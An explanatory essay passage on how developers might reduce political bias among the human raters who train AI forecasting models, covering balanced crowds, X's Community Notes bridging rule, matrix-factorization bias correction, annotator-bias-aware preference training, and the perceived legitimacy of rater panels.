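Crowds made up only of analytical thinkers, politically knowledgeable people or Democrats did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly more than a balanced crowd of the same size, but they needed only about half as many people to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Allen and colleagues also cite experiments on issues such as immigration and unemployment in which group judgments beat individual ones even when everyone belonged to the same party, although mixed groups did better.

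This is encouraging for a developer with a small budget, but the fact-checkers were judging claims that were already true or false, and agreement with them is not quite the same as accuracy. For forecasts, a developer could instead use the outcomes to check whether the forecasts a mixed panel prefers get better Brier scores than those a one-sided panel prefers.

### Requiring agreement across camps

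The social media platform X goes further than equal weighting. In its Community Notes system, users write notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X originally published a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. Since February 28, 2022, it has published a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X doesn't have to ask anyone for their party. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain that the system places raters and notes on a line according to past ratings, so that people who rate alike are close together. It then fits this formula:

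predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If a note is popular only with people on one side, the last term accounts for much of its support, so the note gets a lower helpfulness value. To be published, a note needs a value of at least 0.40 and must pass several other checks.

Suppose 70 raters are at position +1 and 30 are at −1, all are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

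| | Average rating from the 70 | Average rating from the 30 | Average of all 100 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note popular with one side | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Note popular with both sides | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Both notes have the same average rating, but only the second has enough cross-party support. (The real system also shrinks its estimates toward zero when a note has few ratings.)

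The rule change seems to have made ratings less partisan. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors' behavior before and after it. Contributors gave each other more negative ratings under the new rule, but a score for how neatly they split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The platform and its users were also changing, so the rule may not be the only cause.

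The evidence that the notes got better is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

The rule's more obvious drawback is that it leaves many good notes unpublished. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper about the system's use in different languages, cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It also cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. Notes are also slow. According to Bertani and colleagues, they appear 26 hours after the post on average, while a post typically gets half of its reposts within about six hours.

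A single line may also miss important disagreements. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 213 million ratings, they found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a developer who balanced a panel by party could still end up with too many people who distrust health agencies, and their ratings might skew forecasts about a vaccine.

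For forecasts, the biggest difficulty is that an answer both camps accept may be wrong. Suppose A's supporters would like to hear that A has an 80% chance of winning, and B's supporters would like to hear 20%. Suppose also that each rater penalizes a forecast equally for its squared distance from the probability the evidence supports and from the number they would like. If the evidence gives A a 35% chance, a panel split evenly between the camps will rate a forecast of 42.5% highest on average. If the evidence gives A only a 5% chance, the panel will rate 27.5% highest.

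In this example, balancing the panel removes either party's advantage but pulls every forecast toward 50%. This didn't happen with the flat 0.9-point bonus, because a flat bonus doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from the number a rater wants. Developers would need to look at real ratings to learn which description is more accurate.

X can also leave a disputed note unpublished, but a chatbot has to say something when asked a question. A developer could train only on ratings where the camps agreed, but would then have little data on the most divisive forecasts.

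### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A winner of IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2*, a contest to find better ways of predicting world events, has proposed using past outcomes to correct political bias. IARPA scored the entries on 304 questions over nine months. The winner says that correcting individual forecasters' biases was one of the most effective techniques in their entry, but the published results list only the winners and their prizes, so they don't show how much the correction helped.

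The method assumes that political bias produces errors of this form:

error = question's political charge × forecaster's bias

A question about tomorrow's rain has a charge near zero, so even a strong partisan should answer it without political bias. "Will A's party win the seat?" and "Will inflation rise if A takes office?" have charges with opposite signs, because A's supporters hope the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no.

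Suppose three people have answered many resolved questions of each kind. The table shows how many percentage points their forecasts were above or below the actual frequencies.

| Kind of question | Strong supporter of A | Mild supporter of A | Supporter of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's party wins a seat | +20 | +10 | −20 |
| Inflation rises under A | −10 | −5 | +10 |
| It rains tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

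*Matrix factorization* finds a number for each row and each column so that their products match the table. Here, charges of 1, −0.5 and 0 and biases of 20, 10 and −20 reproduce all nine entries. Real errors would not fit exactly, so the method finds the numbers whose products come closest.

The three people now give A's party a 55%, 45% and 15% chance of winning a new seat. If the question has a charge of 1, subtracting each person's bias gives 35% for all three. The simple average is 38%. The developer doesn't need to know the new question's charge in advance, because only a charge of 1 makes the three corrected forecasts agree.

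A developer could treat ratings the same way. Suppose that on resolved questions, one rater's scores for forecasts favoring A were 0.9 points higher than the forecasts' accuracy justified. The rater now gives 4.2 points to a forecast that A has a 55% chance and 3.6 to a forecast of 35%. Subtracting 0.9 from the first rating leaves 3.3, so the 35% forecast has the higher rating.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tests a similar correction on preference data, without using outcomes. It estimates how strongly each annotator favors a given feature of an answer, such as its length. The model then learns less from choices that the annotator's bias already explains and more from choices that go against that bias.

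In one test, simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary training on their choices raised the model's probability of using a favored kind of name from about 50% to 96%. The correction removed 81–95% of this increase. With real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers, it removed about half of the increase in length.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that preference data alone can reveal differences between annotators' biases but not a bias they all share. If every annotator prefers hopeful forecasts, the data look the same whether those forecasts are really better or everyone is biased. Developers then have to decide how often the model should make hopeful forecasts. Outcomes can help them decide, because a group that is always too hopeful will be wrong too often.

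Outcomes are noisy, though, so it takes many resolved questions to measure one person's bias. Differences between people are much easier to measure. If one person gives candidate A a 55% chance and another gives 15%, their errors will differ by 40 points whoever wins.

A bias measured on one topic may also be the wrong correction for another. The contest winner expects people's biases on different political issues to be strongly related, but Stolp and colleagues found a correlation of only .35 between their two pairs of topics. If the rater in the example gave a bonus of only 0.3 points on the new topic, the corrected ratings should be 3.9 and 3.6, and subtracting 0.9 would reverse a preference that had nothing to do with politics. The method can use several bias numbers for each person, but estimating them takes more data.

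Raters might also learn to get around the correction. Someone who knows that the developer will subtract 0.9 points could exaggerate by another 0.9. They could also limit their bias to forecasts that can never be checked, such as what a losing candidate would have done. Partisans might fight over which questions the developer uses to measure bias, as they can over the choice of training questions. The developer would also keep a record of each rater's political leanings, which many raters would reasonably object to.

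### Who chooses the raters

Even a fair panel may seem unfair to people who dislike its decisions. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of various panels that would decide whether social media posts are harmfully misleading. Participants imagined that they disagreed with a decision the panel had made, then rated the panel on a seven-point scale.

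| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three ordinary people, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three ordinary people from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

People thought the head of the company had about as much right to decide as a coin flip did. They rated panels of ordinary people much more highly when the panels had 30 members who had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss their decisions. A representative panel of this kind scored 4.21 and a balanced one 4.15, about the same as a panel of three experts. Increasing the panel to 3,000 members made no further difference.

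Republicans considered the best panels of ordinary people more legitimate than the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts. Participants were judging hypothetical panels that would assess misleading posts, so they might feel differently about people who rate election forecasts. But the results suggest that a developer who picks raters privately will have trouble persuading the public that the raters are fair.

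Politics is already part of this debate. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* discusses US government memorandum M-26-04, which sets "Unbiased AI Principles" for the AI that federal agencies buy. A company that turned away raters for being too conservative or too liberal could easily be accused of political discrimination, even if it was trying to balance the panel.

Screening raters for quality can also have a partisan effect. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, a panel of Democrats needed about half as many people as a balanced panel to match the fact-checkers' level of agreement. A developer who wanted the cheapest panel that agreed with fact-checkers might therefore recruit mostly Democrats. Allen and colleagues chose not to pay participants for agreeing with the fact-checkers because that would have exposed the crowd to the accusations of liberal bias that fact-checkers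 face.

Selecting raters by their forecasting record can favor one party if the test covers a single election. Suppose Party A and Party B are evenly matched in 100 races. Party A's supporters give it a 60% chance in each race, and Party B's supporters give it 40%, so both groups are equally biased. Polls miss in the same direction everywhere, and Party A wins 70 races. Its supporters then have an average Brier score of 0.22, and Party B's supporters have 0.30. A developer who required a score below 0.25 would accept all of Party A's supporters and none of Party B's. Testing raters on several elections, including some that each party won, would make this much less likely.
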